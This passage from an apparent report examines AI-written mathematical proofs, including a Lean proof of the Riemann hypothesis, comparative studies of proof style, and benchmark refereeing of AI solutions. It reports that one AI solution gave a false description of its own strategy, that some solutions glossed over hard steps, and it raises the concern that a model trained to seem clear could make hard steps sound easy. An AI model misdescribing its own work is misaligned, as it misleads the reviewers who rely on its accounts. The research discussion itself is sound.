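The hard step, which the atlas calls the arithmetic supply, proves such an upper limit for chosen combinations of these sums. The limit holds only in certain windows from Y to Y^1.5, which occur arbitrarily far out. A window starting at a million, for example, would end at a billion. The excess inside these windows is at most y^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes.

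The next step uses this limit to show that a region contains no zeros. Suppose a zero had real part 0.6. Choosing ε = 0.01 makes the limit y^0.59, and far enough out the swings would exceed it. To show that the swings would appear inside the windows and that the combination doesn't cancel them, the proof uses an integral transform that turns the zero into a pole, a point where the transformed function becomes infinite, and then takes high derivatives. So no zero has a real part above 1/2.

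Finally, the zeros are symmetric around the line, so a zero with real part 0.3 would require one with real part 0.7, which the previous step ruled out. All the zeros must therefore lie on the line.

People understand the last two steps fairly well. The reflection is in textbooks, and the analysis uses standard tools. Naskręcki's project also isolated these two steps in Lean, with the upper limit as an explicit assumption, and Lean's kernel accepted them separately. A mathematician who assumes the upper limit can follow the rest of the proof.

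The upper limit is still obscure. The best short description of it is in a later paper by the company Axiom Math, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). The proof uses the chain of theta lifts to build a determinant, which is a single number computed from a square table. It then limits the determinant's size from above and below. The main parts of the two limits agree, so they cancel, leaving the limit on the sum over primes.

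A much simpler example shows how two limits on one number can give information about primes. A nonzero whole number divisible by both 8 and 25 must be at least 200, so a nonzero whole number less than 200 can't be divisible by both. In general, the more primes divide a number, and the more times each one does, the larger the number has to be, so an upper limit on its size gives an upper limit on a sum over those primes. The determinant probably behaves similarly, which would explain why the estimate works in only one direction.

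The analogy leaves out the difficult parts, such as why a chain of theta lifts should give a determinant with the right properties and why the errors stay small over √X lifts. The proof controls the errors with deep results about Galois representations, which record the symmetries of solutions to equations as matrices. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying in Quanta Magazine that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge's own understanding of the proof also stops at this point.

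### Shorter versions and guides

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein tested the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The compact edition has 794 files and is about 230 times shorter than the original proof, but still proves everything from Mathlib and the three standard axioms.

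A proof can shrink because someone finds a better idea, as the chessboard proof did when people added colour balance, or because someone removes repetition. Rubinstein describes Sernau's version as a rewriting of the original development, which suggests that Sernau mostly removed repetition. If so, the length of the original had little to do with the mathematics. Even the compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page. The readable edition is four times as long, presumably because shortening a Lean proof makes it harder to follow.

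Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The first version appeared one day after the announcement and had 164 pages. The second appeared a day later and had 265. The guide is meant to present the proof in the style of classical number theory, and it includes a full treatment of the simplest case, which involves the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight.

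The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates for Dirichlet characters. It proves the estimates from published theorems. The main inequality bounds a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, but proves none of them outright. It also lists what remains to be written and which facts it takes from the Lean proof.

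A reader of the guide has to trust the machine on these hypotheses, but they do not put the theorem in doubt, because the Lean proof has no such gaps. The guide could also describe the Lean proof wrongly. The kernel checks the theorem but not the guide, so a fluent but mistaken account of one of the thirteen hypotheses could go unnoticed for a while. The hypotheses are still useful, because an expert can take one, stated in familiar terms, and try to prove it, which is much more manageable than reading 17 million lines.

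McBurnett lists two shorter accounts. Rubinstein followed the guide with a 45-page outline of Sernau's version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in writing a 73-page account that states which steps it assumes without proof. Several accounts were available by the end of November, but none of them appears to give a complete proof of the upper limit on paper.

Attempts to map the whole archive show that readers are still far from understanding it. Naskręcki's atlas links 107 of the archive's definitions and theorems to an explanation. A kernel has to check almost 1.5 million, though many are routine or generated by Lean itself. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* uses a simple classifier to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to. The guesses match a language model's classification of the same file only about half the time. Another reader tried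 to match the steps of Alpöge's timeline to places in the code and marked some of the matches as weak.

It is too early to conclude much from this. Experts explained the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, but they had a paper to start from. According to Torres, Aaronson expects people to need years to distil the ideas in the Riemann hypothesis proof.

### An extension that people only partly understand

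On 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math posted its paper extending the method to the zeta functions of totally real number fields. To get a number field, you add the root of an equation to the ordinary fractions. The equation x³ − 4x − 1 = 0, for example, gives a totally real field because all three of its solutions, about −1.86, −0.25 and 2.11, are real. Adding √2 also gives a totally real field, but Alpöge and Claude's theorem about Dirichlet L-functions had already covered that one, because its zeta function is the product of the Riemann zeta function and one of these L-functions. The cubic field's zeta function is not such a product, so the result for it is new.

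The original proof compares the two limits on abelian varieties, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. The extension needed abelian varieties with different symmetries, chosen for each field. Axiom Math also used Cureton and Thorner's earlier boundary of 31/32 and three further results from published papers. The Lean version of the extension assumes these three results and checks only the deduction from them, so it requires a little more trust than the original.

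A quick extension like this would be excellent evidence of understanding if people had found the proof. But the paper's page on the preprint server Hexagon lists human understanding as "some parts". The paper's text mixes human and AI writing.

The extension shows that the proof contains a method, not just a long calculation that happens to succeed in one case. But it is weak evidence that people could have extended the method without the machine. If experts still couldn't explain the upper limit in a few years, while AI systems kept extending it to new families of functions, that would be roughly what believers in incommensurability predict. Nine days is far too short to tell whether this will happen.

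The paper may still have helped people. Its abstract describes the core of the argument in three sentences and names the published theorems that control each part, so a specialist in any of those theorems can start with the part it controls.

### The proof that a person wrote

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposed a proof of the same generalised hypothesis (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026). Masullo had used no AI. The Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had studied the draft for months and given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, but Vakil released the draft early because of Alpöge's announcement. He hoped people would check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

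Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems within hours. Number 10 quotes Conrad as saying that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision", and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself considers it far from ready. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed, and that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

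Some of the 293 may just be misprints. The single step is a much bigger problem. If it is equivalent to the hypothesis, the rest of the manuscript has not made the hypothesis any easier to prove. The step is presumably true, since the hypothesis is, but Masullo still needs to prove it without assuming the hypothesis, so the draft is not yet a proof.

Masullo's manuscript is nevertheless much easier to read than Alpöge and Claude's proof. A person wrote it in ordinary mathematical language and can answer questions about every page. Even so, one of the most qualified readers in the world spent months on it without reaching a final verdict, whereas programs settled in a day whether Alpöge and Claude's 17 million lines were correct. The manuscript also had a central gap, which people located quickly only after they had started to translate the text into Lean. Some of Masullo's ideas may still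 be useful, and mathematicians can judge that by reading the draft.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Length alone doesn't explain why the Riemann proof is opaque. In August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is almost as long, but mathematicians had understood its ideas for three decades.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, partly in joint work with Richard Taylor. Anthropic gives its length as 129 pages, and checking it took months. During that time, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

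The argument starts from an assumed solution to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, for some prime p of at least 5, and uses it to define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). Wiles showed that this curve must correspond to a modular form. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the curve meets a condition needed to apply Ken Ribet's theorem, which converts the modular form into a much simpler one. But no modular form of that simpler kind exists, so the assumed solution cannot exist either. Each step is hard, but a number theorist can explain what it does and why it is there.

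Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024 and expected it to take years. Claude formalised it in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics for it and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They gave occasional advice about priorities. The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Most of it is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib.

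The text of this archive is as unreadable as that of the Riemann hypothesis archive. Unlike that proof, this one follows a published exposition, by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor, which readers can consult if they get lost in the Lean. The formal proof is long partly because Lean requires every routine step, and partly because Claude had to formalize a great deal of established theory that Mathlib did not have.

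Established theory can't account for most of the 17 million lines in the original Riemann archive, even though the argument uses so much of that theory. Sernau's compact edition also has to prove whatever theory it needs, and it does so in 76,000 lines. Those lines may be unusually dense, but not by enough to explain the difference.

An episode from the Fermat project shows how much it helps to have an older proof for comparison. On the sixth day, a human reviewer remarked that the formal proof did not seem to use Mazur's 1978 argument, the one people usually cite. Claude rechecked the finished statements and agreed that it had followed a different argument of Mazur's, from 1977. The reviewer could notice this because both arguments had been in print for almost fifty years. Readers of the Riemann proof can recognise some of its ingredients in the same way, but they have no earlier proof to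 compare it with.

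## Do machine-written proofs differ measurably from human ones?

Claude's first proof of the Riemann hypothesis was about 230 times longer than the compact edition that followed five days later. A single archive can't show whether machine-written proofs are usually so much longer than they need to be. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers compared whole collections of machine-written proofs with human ones and found clear differences in how they reuse and cite earlier results. It is much less clear what causes these differences or whether they matter to a reader.

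### Lemmas as compression

A lemma saves space when a proof uses the same fact more than once. Suppose a proof relies in four places on the fact that a certain number is prime, and showing this takes ten steps. Repeating those steps each time takes 40 steps in total. With a lemma, the total is 15, made up of ten steps to show the fact, one to name it and four to cite it. If the proof uses the fact only once, a lemma increases the count from ten steps to 12.

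Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, argue that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the vast number of other valid deductions. Their simplest example is place notation, which represents a million with seven digits instead of a million strokes. They calculate that one entry in Mathlib would run to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols if someone wrote out everything it depends on in full.

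They studied only Mathlib. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared human proofs with AI-written ones, using a random sample of 96 of the 524 Lean projects in OpenAI's public library. The sample contains about 26,000 proofs of at least ten steps, and Mathlib has about 143,000. Because Mathlib's reviewers polish its proofs, Aryal added about 3,200 proofs from two human research projects that, like OpenAI's, aim at particular theorems. Aryal also included a smaller collection of proofs on sphere packing, written by an AI system called Gauss.

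Comparing the wording of the proofs turned out to be a poor test. OpenAI's code was much harder for a simple language model trained on Mathlib to predict, but the names of lemmas and other objects accounted for three-quarters of the gap. Aryal therefore measured the underlying proofs that Lean's kernel checks.

For each proof, a program replaces every intermediate claim with its full justification, as in the 40-step version above. It then finds repeated pieces and names those worth naming. The resulting reduction in length is the available compression, and the author's own intermediate claims achieve some share of it. Aryal measures compression on a logarithmic scale, where halving a proof's length counts as 1. In the example, an author who named the fact but proved it again in two of the four places would need 33 steps and achieve about a fifth of the available compression.

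| Collection | Compression realised, all proofs | Compression realised, proofs without automation | Proofs that their intermediate claims make longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (AI) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The middle column matters because Lean users can use small programs, called tactics, to do routine arithmetic and algebra. These tactics write long, repetitive justifications into the proof, whose parts an author can't name. OpenAI's proofs use them about five times as often as Mathlib's. When proofs that use them are excluded, the gap is smaller but still large. The human research projects then come close to Mathlib, so a lack of polish probably doesn't explain OpenAI's lower share.

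The percentages make the practical difference look bigger than it is. Averaged proof by proof, naming could shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 8% and Mathlib's by about 3%, and the claims in them achieve about 2% in both collections. So OpenAI's model saves about as much as Mathlib's contributors do, but leaves more repetition behind, much of it inside the automation. The results for individual projects also overlap considerably. If you picked one project at random from each collection and ignored proofs with automation, OpenAI's would achieve the larger share of its possible saving about 36% of the time.

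Aryal's program counts only exact repeats. To show that a sum of three squares never leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, a mathematician would first prove that any single square leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4. An author who instead repeats the argument for x², y² and z² has missed a useful lemma, but the program doesn't count this as missed compression because the three versions aren't identical. Much of what mathematicians value in a lemma is this kind of generality, and Aryal leaves open how to measure it.

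The last column of the table covers intermediate claims that don't shorten the proof. For example, to prove a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, a Lean proof might first state that a ≤ c and then use this only once, which makes the proof longer. Mathlib's contributors also use about three-quarters of their intermediate claims only once, which helps to organise a proof without shortening it. A proof with more of these claims could therefore be both longer and easier to follow.

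In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) found the same habit in four other AI-written libraries. The average theorem in these libraries contains between 0.81 and 3.22 intermediate claims, depending on the library, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in Mathlib and two other human-written libraries. In two of the AI-written libraries, at least half the text belongs to results that the library uses exactly once, compared with about a third in Mathlib.

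But the Mathlib community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which average 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem. A proof written to settle a single question may look like this whoever writes it. Purpose doesn't explain every difference, though. In the AI-written libraries, between 14% and 37% of definitions and theorems are marked private, so that no other file can use them, compared with only 3.3% in the human archive.

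### Proving Euclid again

These differences might disappear in ordinary prose, which, unlike Lean, doesn't require every routine step. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model received the statement and the definitions, postulates, common notions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The human baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation, which records what each proof cites.

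Citation distance is how far back in the *Elements* a cited result appears. Book III has 37 propositions, so when the fourth proposition of Book IV cites the sixteenth of Book III, the distance is 25. The average distance was 111.2 in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs and 86.3 in Heath's text, and the medians were 61 and 38. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Citing these tends to increase the distance, because Li and colleagues place postulates and common notions at the start of the *Elements*. However, Opus's distances were still longer when they counted only citations of earlier propositions, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

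In Proposition 18 of Book V, for example, Euclid proves that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction from three earlier theorems about proportion. The AI proof cites none of those theorems and instead shows directly that the new ratios satisfy Euclid's definition of equal ratios.

Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". They argue that people establish theorems partly to save effort later, and so cite the most powerful ones available. The models worked from a list that didn't mark late theorems as better tools than early definitions. This explanation is plausible, but the list can't be the whole reason, because GPT-6 Astra's citations hardly changed when the researchers told it to prefer mature, established propositions.

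Some of the difference may arise only because the models had to record everything they used, whereas Euclid often relies on a definition without mentioning it. About 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's route and differed only in the level of detail. Another 27% took a different route, and nearly half of the extra citations in those proofs were to results that Euclid's own proof depends on indirectly.

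Showing that AI has its own style would also require comparing human authors with each other, which Li and colleagues could not do because they had only one human text. Two runs of Opus shared on average 68% of the sources cited in either proof, while a run of Opus and Heath's text shared 37%. This shows that the model is consistent. But if two modern textbooks also overlapped by about 37%, the model would differ from Euclid no more than two human authors differ from each other.

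### Do machine proofs draw on more fields?

Several mathematicians, including Tao, have remarked that proofs found with AI range over more areas of mathematics than human proofs. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to map this. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic, then placed the steps of five Lean proofs in these fields according to the names of the files and of the results inside them. AI discovered two of the proofs (the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes with an outside force). People discovered the other three: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with few different sums.

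The Riemann proof has the widest range of the five proofs on both measures. Its steps are as spread out as if they were divided equally among 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join two different fields.

Zador warns that the map came from automatic analysis by someone who is not a mathematician, and that the sorting was rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Sorting files by field is unreliable, as the other attempt to classify the Riemann archive showed. With five proofs of five different theorems, we also can't tell whether a difference comes from the author or the subject. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, might have to combine many fields.

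*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) avoided that last difficulty by comparing AI and human texts about the same 11 problems. Text classifiers scored the AI texts 0.86 standard deviations higher for connecting different fields and 1.18 lower for explaining methods, where a standard deviation measures how much the human papers on a problem vary. These scores depend on wording, so a text could score high by mentioning connections that its proof barely uses. The result still modestly supports what mathematicians have said about breadth.

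### Tools, training or concepts?

Aryal tested how much the tools contribute by comparing the kinds of steps in each proof and ignoring the names. By this measure, OpenAI's proofs differ from Mathlib's 5.8 times as much as a random sample of Mathlib differs from the rest. When Aryal counted each call to an automated tactic as a single step, the figure fell to 3.7. For the human research projects, it fell from 1.8 to 1.1, about what chance would produce. Tools therefore explain most of the difference between human research code and Mathlib, but only about a third of the difference for OpenAI's proofs. Some of the rest may be due to subject matter, which the test did not control for. The proofs of Euclid's propositions did not involve Lean, so its tools cannot explain any differences there.

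Training is a more likely cause, although none of these studies varied it. If a system is rewarded when Lean accepts a proof, it gets no further reward for making the proof tidier. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) reports Tao's observation that agents rarely work out on their own how to reorganise their proofs to make them readable. They can do so when asked, as the shorter Riemann proof shows. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes training a separate model to rewrite finished solutions so that they are easier to check, and reports some improvement in legibility without a loss of accuracy. This suggests that finding a proof and presenting it are separate skills, and that developers have mostly rewarded the first.

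Instructions can also change a model's style. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 382 competition problems at high-school level. Nearly every model wrote shorter proofs when asked, but a strong request lowered the typical model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points because models began to skip important steps.

The evidence that models use different concepts is weak. Petrov and colleagues found that 24% of correct AI solutions used a technique that did not match any human solution they had collected. But 31% of the human solutions did not match any AI solution either, and the human collection was incomplete. In number theory, the unmatched solutions often used obscure techniques already in the literature. The Euclid proofs also use mostly the same results as the human ones.

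These methods would probably miss an alien concept. The models working on Euclid could cite only what was on Euclid's list, and Zador's map includes only fields that people already recognise. Aryal's measures would detect an unfamiliar idea only if it changed how often the proof repeats itself or what kinds of steps it uses. So the studies offer little support for incommensurability, but they do not seriously test it.

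### Does any measure track understanding?

Aryal, Zador and Li and colleagues did not test any readers. Li and colleagues expect long citation distances to make a proof harder to read, since the reader has to remember much earlier results. They also suggest that building from the ground up may make AI proofs wordy. Their data cast some doubt on this, because GPT-6 Astra cited the most sources per proof and wrote the shortest AI proofs, averaging 375 words compared with 568 for Opus.

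In *Reasoning is topologically simple*, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026) measured something that sounds closer to readability. They go through a paper sentence by sentence and link the words that appear together. Suppose one sentence contains "odd" and "square", another "square" and "remainder", and a third "odd" and "remainder". The links form a triangle with a gap in the middle, which stays open until a sentence uses all three words. The score is the total time such gaps stay open, divided by the total for the same words in random order, so a lower score means the text brings its ideas together sooner.

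Kapulkin and Kershaw paired 135 of OpenAI's October papers with human papers in the same fields, and the human paper had the lower score in 93% of pairs. The median score was 0.583 for the human papers and 0.722 for OpenAI's. All the human papers came from top journals, so referees and editors had probably helped to improve them. Kapulkin and Kershaw also say they can't rule out writing style as the cause of the difference, and they did not ask anyone which papers were easier to follow.

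*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested AI judges on 218 Lean definitions and theorems that Mathlib's human reviewers had sent back for revision and later accepted. The judges rated the accepted version above the original in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases, depending on the model. Reviewers care about naming conventions and whether a result fits the library, as well as clarity, so they can prefer a revised proof that is no easier to understand.

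Petrov and colleagues came closest to measuring what readers find easy. Annotators compared pairs of correct proofs and chose the one that was easier to follow. An AI judge agreed with them about 85% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another. The annotators agreed only 58% of the time on which proof was more concise, because different proofs were wordy in different ways. This is a problem for using length as a measure of clarity. The study was small, with four annotators, three of whom had co-written the paper, and all four judged school-level problems.

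Readers can find a proof easy to follow without understanding it. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that expert readers look for the big picture and for methods they can reuse, and try out claims on examples. None of these studies tested understanding directly by giving readers two versions of the same proof, one with its repetitions compressed into lemmas and one without, and then asking them to rebuild the argument or apply it to a new case.

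## Can AI systems explain their own results to mathematicians?

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It argued that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that AI companies may damage the field by racing to solve its open problems. More than 7,200 people signed it within five days. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed about the purpose of mathematics, but asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but never good at explaining them.

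If AI systems learn to explain their proofs, much of the opacity of machine-found mathematics could be temporary. Even people who doubt that AI can replace mathematicians accept part of this. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) concedes that an AI that wrote textbooks, recorded lectures and answered questions about its own theorems could help people as a good teacher does.

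### Ten problems and thirty referees

The best evidence on how well current systems write comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on ten contributed problems, each with a proof of at most eight pages. Several leading models had failed to solve them in half-hour trials. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used with a single prompt. The other three were harnesses built by university teams, programs that call existing models many times to draft and check an answer.

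The systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 experts refereed them without knowing which system had written each one. The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and both grades counted as a pass. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

The referees commented on the exposition but did not grade it separately. The organisers told them that bad writing alone could not put a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions". A pass is therefore weak evidence of how well a solution explains its result, and the referees' comments are more useful for judging this.

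Two solutions to a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) received the top grade. One followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as a referee put it. A referee found the other's arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line. In a solution to a different problem, the system described its strategy, and a referee called this passage "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". The proof was still correct, because no step relied on the description. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof could misdescribe that proof in the same way.

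A problem in probability shows that a system can prove something new without recognising what it has found. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. For which p do the heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? This condition fails for p = 0.4, for example. With three equally weighted coins, the heads have at least 0.4 of the weight only if two or more coins land heads, which has probability 0.352.

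ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, settled the question for every value of p above 1/3 and for some smaller ones, including a family that the referees thought was new. After a trivial rescaling, its main lemma was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is nearly 40 years old and concerns how many small groups from a list of numbers have a non-negative sum. ProofCouncil did not identify this connection. The mathematicians who set the problem considered it the main novelty of their own solution, and used it with a published theorem to cover every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Identifying the connection would have helped ProofCouncil prove more, and would also have helped its readers.

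The referees judged one of ChatGPT's solutions perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human one, and a referee of a ProofCouncil solution called it the closest to something an actual mathematician might write. But none of the solutions to the problems in discrete geometry and combinatorial topology included a figure, though mathematicians in those areas would expect one.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, which attempted ten new problems in October. Referees scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. By this standard, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, solved seven. The other three systems solved four, three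 and none.

First Proof (2026) describes the exposition as "generally weak". About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had negative average scores for exposition, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that four others received full marks. Only one of the ten was wrong, so at least two of the badly written solutions must have been correct. The problems and the marking scheme changed between batches, so the results do not show whether AI writing improved over the summer.

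These conditions also make explaining easier, because the problems have short proofs and the readers were specialists whom the organisers had asked to read every line. Explaining the upper limit in the Riemann proof is much harder.

### Too smooth to learn from

Tao complains that AI-written proofs dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new idea, and the referees found a similar pattern. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to treat routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Another was clear until its most important step, where it offered a vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and several irrelevant citations.

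A solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had a subtler fault. It correctly identified the key property, but the published result it cited establishes that property only almost everywhere, and the proof needed it everywhere. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions. Almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, for instance, but 1/2 isn't. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

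Better writing might not solve this, because Tao thinks exposition can also be over-optimised. He distinguishes artificial friction, such as typos and clumsy phrasing, from the natural friction that remains where the author struggled, such as in a paragraph the author has clearly rewritten several times. An AI system that removes both kinds may leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

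Tao's evidence for this is partly personal. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes he wrote when he was younger. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he looked forward to reading them. But Tao is a reader who succeeded, and Thurston believed that his own difficult papers had helped to drive mathematicians out of a field. Friction probably helps only when it is in the right places and the reader has the time and background to get past it.

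Tao also points out that authors help readers by describing their false starts and how they came to the idea, whereas current AI tools are opaque about how they solve problems. People can also explain their ideas quickly in conversation. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) cites Tao's account of a phone call in which Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work on fluids in half an hour. Tao called it "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI.

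### Can developers train a model to explain?

AI explanations might improve if developers, who have mostly trained models to find proofs, also trained them to explain. Tao assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI tools will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and says their exposition should then improve considerably. Citations have already improved, and the third batch suggests one way to improve them further. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's ten. ProofCouncil is built largely on the same model, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's.

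Citations are relatively easy to check, because a program can look up a paper and search it for the theorem. Checking whether an explanation is good is much harder. Gamburd argues that AI companies made such fast progress in mathematics because they could train models using a proof assistant, which checks proofs at no cost and without a human judge. This training does not reward readability, so Gamburd expects it to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime.

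That prediction assumes that companies will keep rewarding the same thing. They could pay mathematicians to grade explanations, but this would be slow. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, as saying that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Refereeing 39 short proofs took 30 experts, and training a model usually requires far more examples.

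Automatic graders are cheaper, but those developed using First Proof's problems mostly check for errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referee reports into a test in which a program must list a proof's mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a grading policy that accepts expert-level sketches and does not treat missing exposition, by itself, as evidence that a proof fails. This is reasonable for judging correctness, but training a model to satisfy such a grader would do little to reward explanation.

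Developers could instead reward a model when an AI judge, like the one Petrov and colleagues tested, rates its proof as easy to follow. The danger is what Tao calls Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A model rewarded for seeming clear might learn to make the hard step sound easy, which is the smoothness that worries Tao. A better reward would depend on what readers can do after reading the proof.

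### Do readers learn from AI explanations?

No well-known controlled study has tested whether AI explanations of research mathematics improve people's understanding, but mathematicians do use them. Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among many other tasks, and finds these explanations helpful. He adds that the models still need considerable supervision. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself, and he does not treat agreement between the models as conclusive.

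Such reports show that experts find the explanations useful. They can't show how much the experts learned, because people are poor judges of this.

The nearest strong evidence comes from an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints without giving away the answer, and some without AI. In practice sessions, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, but the hint-giving version largely removed this harm.

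Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so their sense of what they had learned was a bad guide to what they could do on their own. The design of the tutor also mattered a great deal, even though both versions used the same model.

This study is far removed from research mathematics. The students were practising exercises, not reading proofs, and GPT-4 is several generations old. A number theorist who wants to understand a proof is also less likely than a teenager to just copy an answer. But experts can mistake fluency for understanding too, and they have few chances to notice when a proof reads smoothly.

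### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's own ideas comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Gamburd quotes the number theorist Peter Sarnak as saying that AlphaZero offers no explanation for its guesses that a human could understand. Schut and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to extract its knowledge in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

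AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took positions where AlphaZero rated one continuation clearly above another. They then looked for a way to weight as few of the numbers as possible so that positions in the higher-rated continuation had higher totals than those in the other. Each weighting was a candidate concept, because it picked out something that AlphaZero's choice of moves apparently favored.

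Most candidates were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. To find concepts that might be new to people, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players and kept the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better. To find concepts that could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a concept strongly, then tested whether it chose the stronger version's moves in other positions with the same concept.

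Four leading grandmasters then studied some of the concepts that remained. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, though some improved much more than others.

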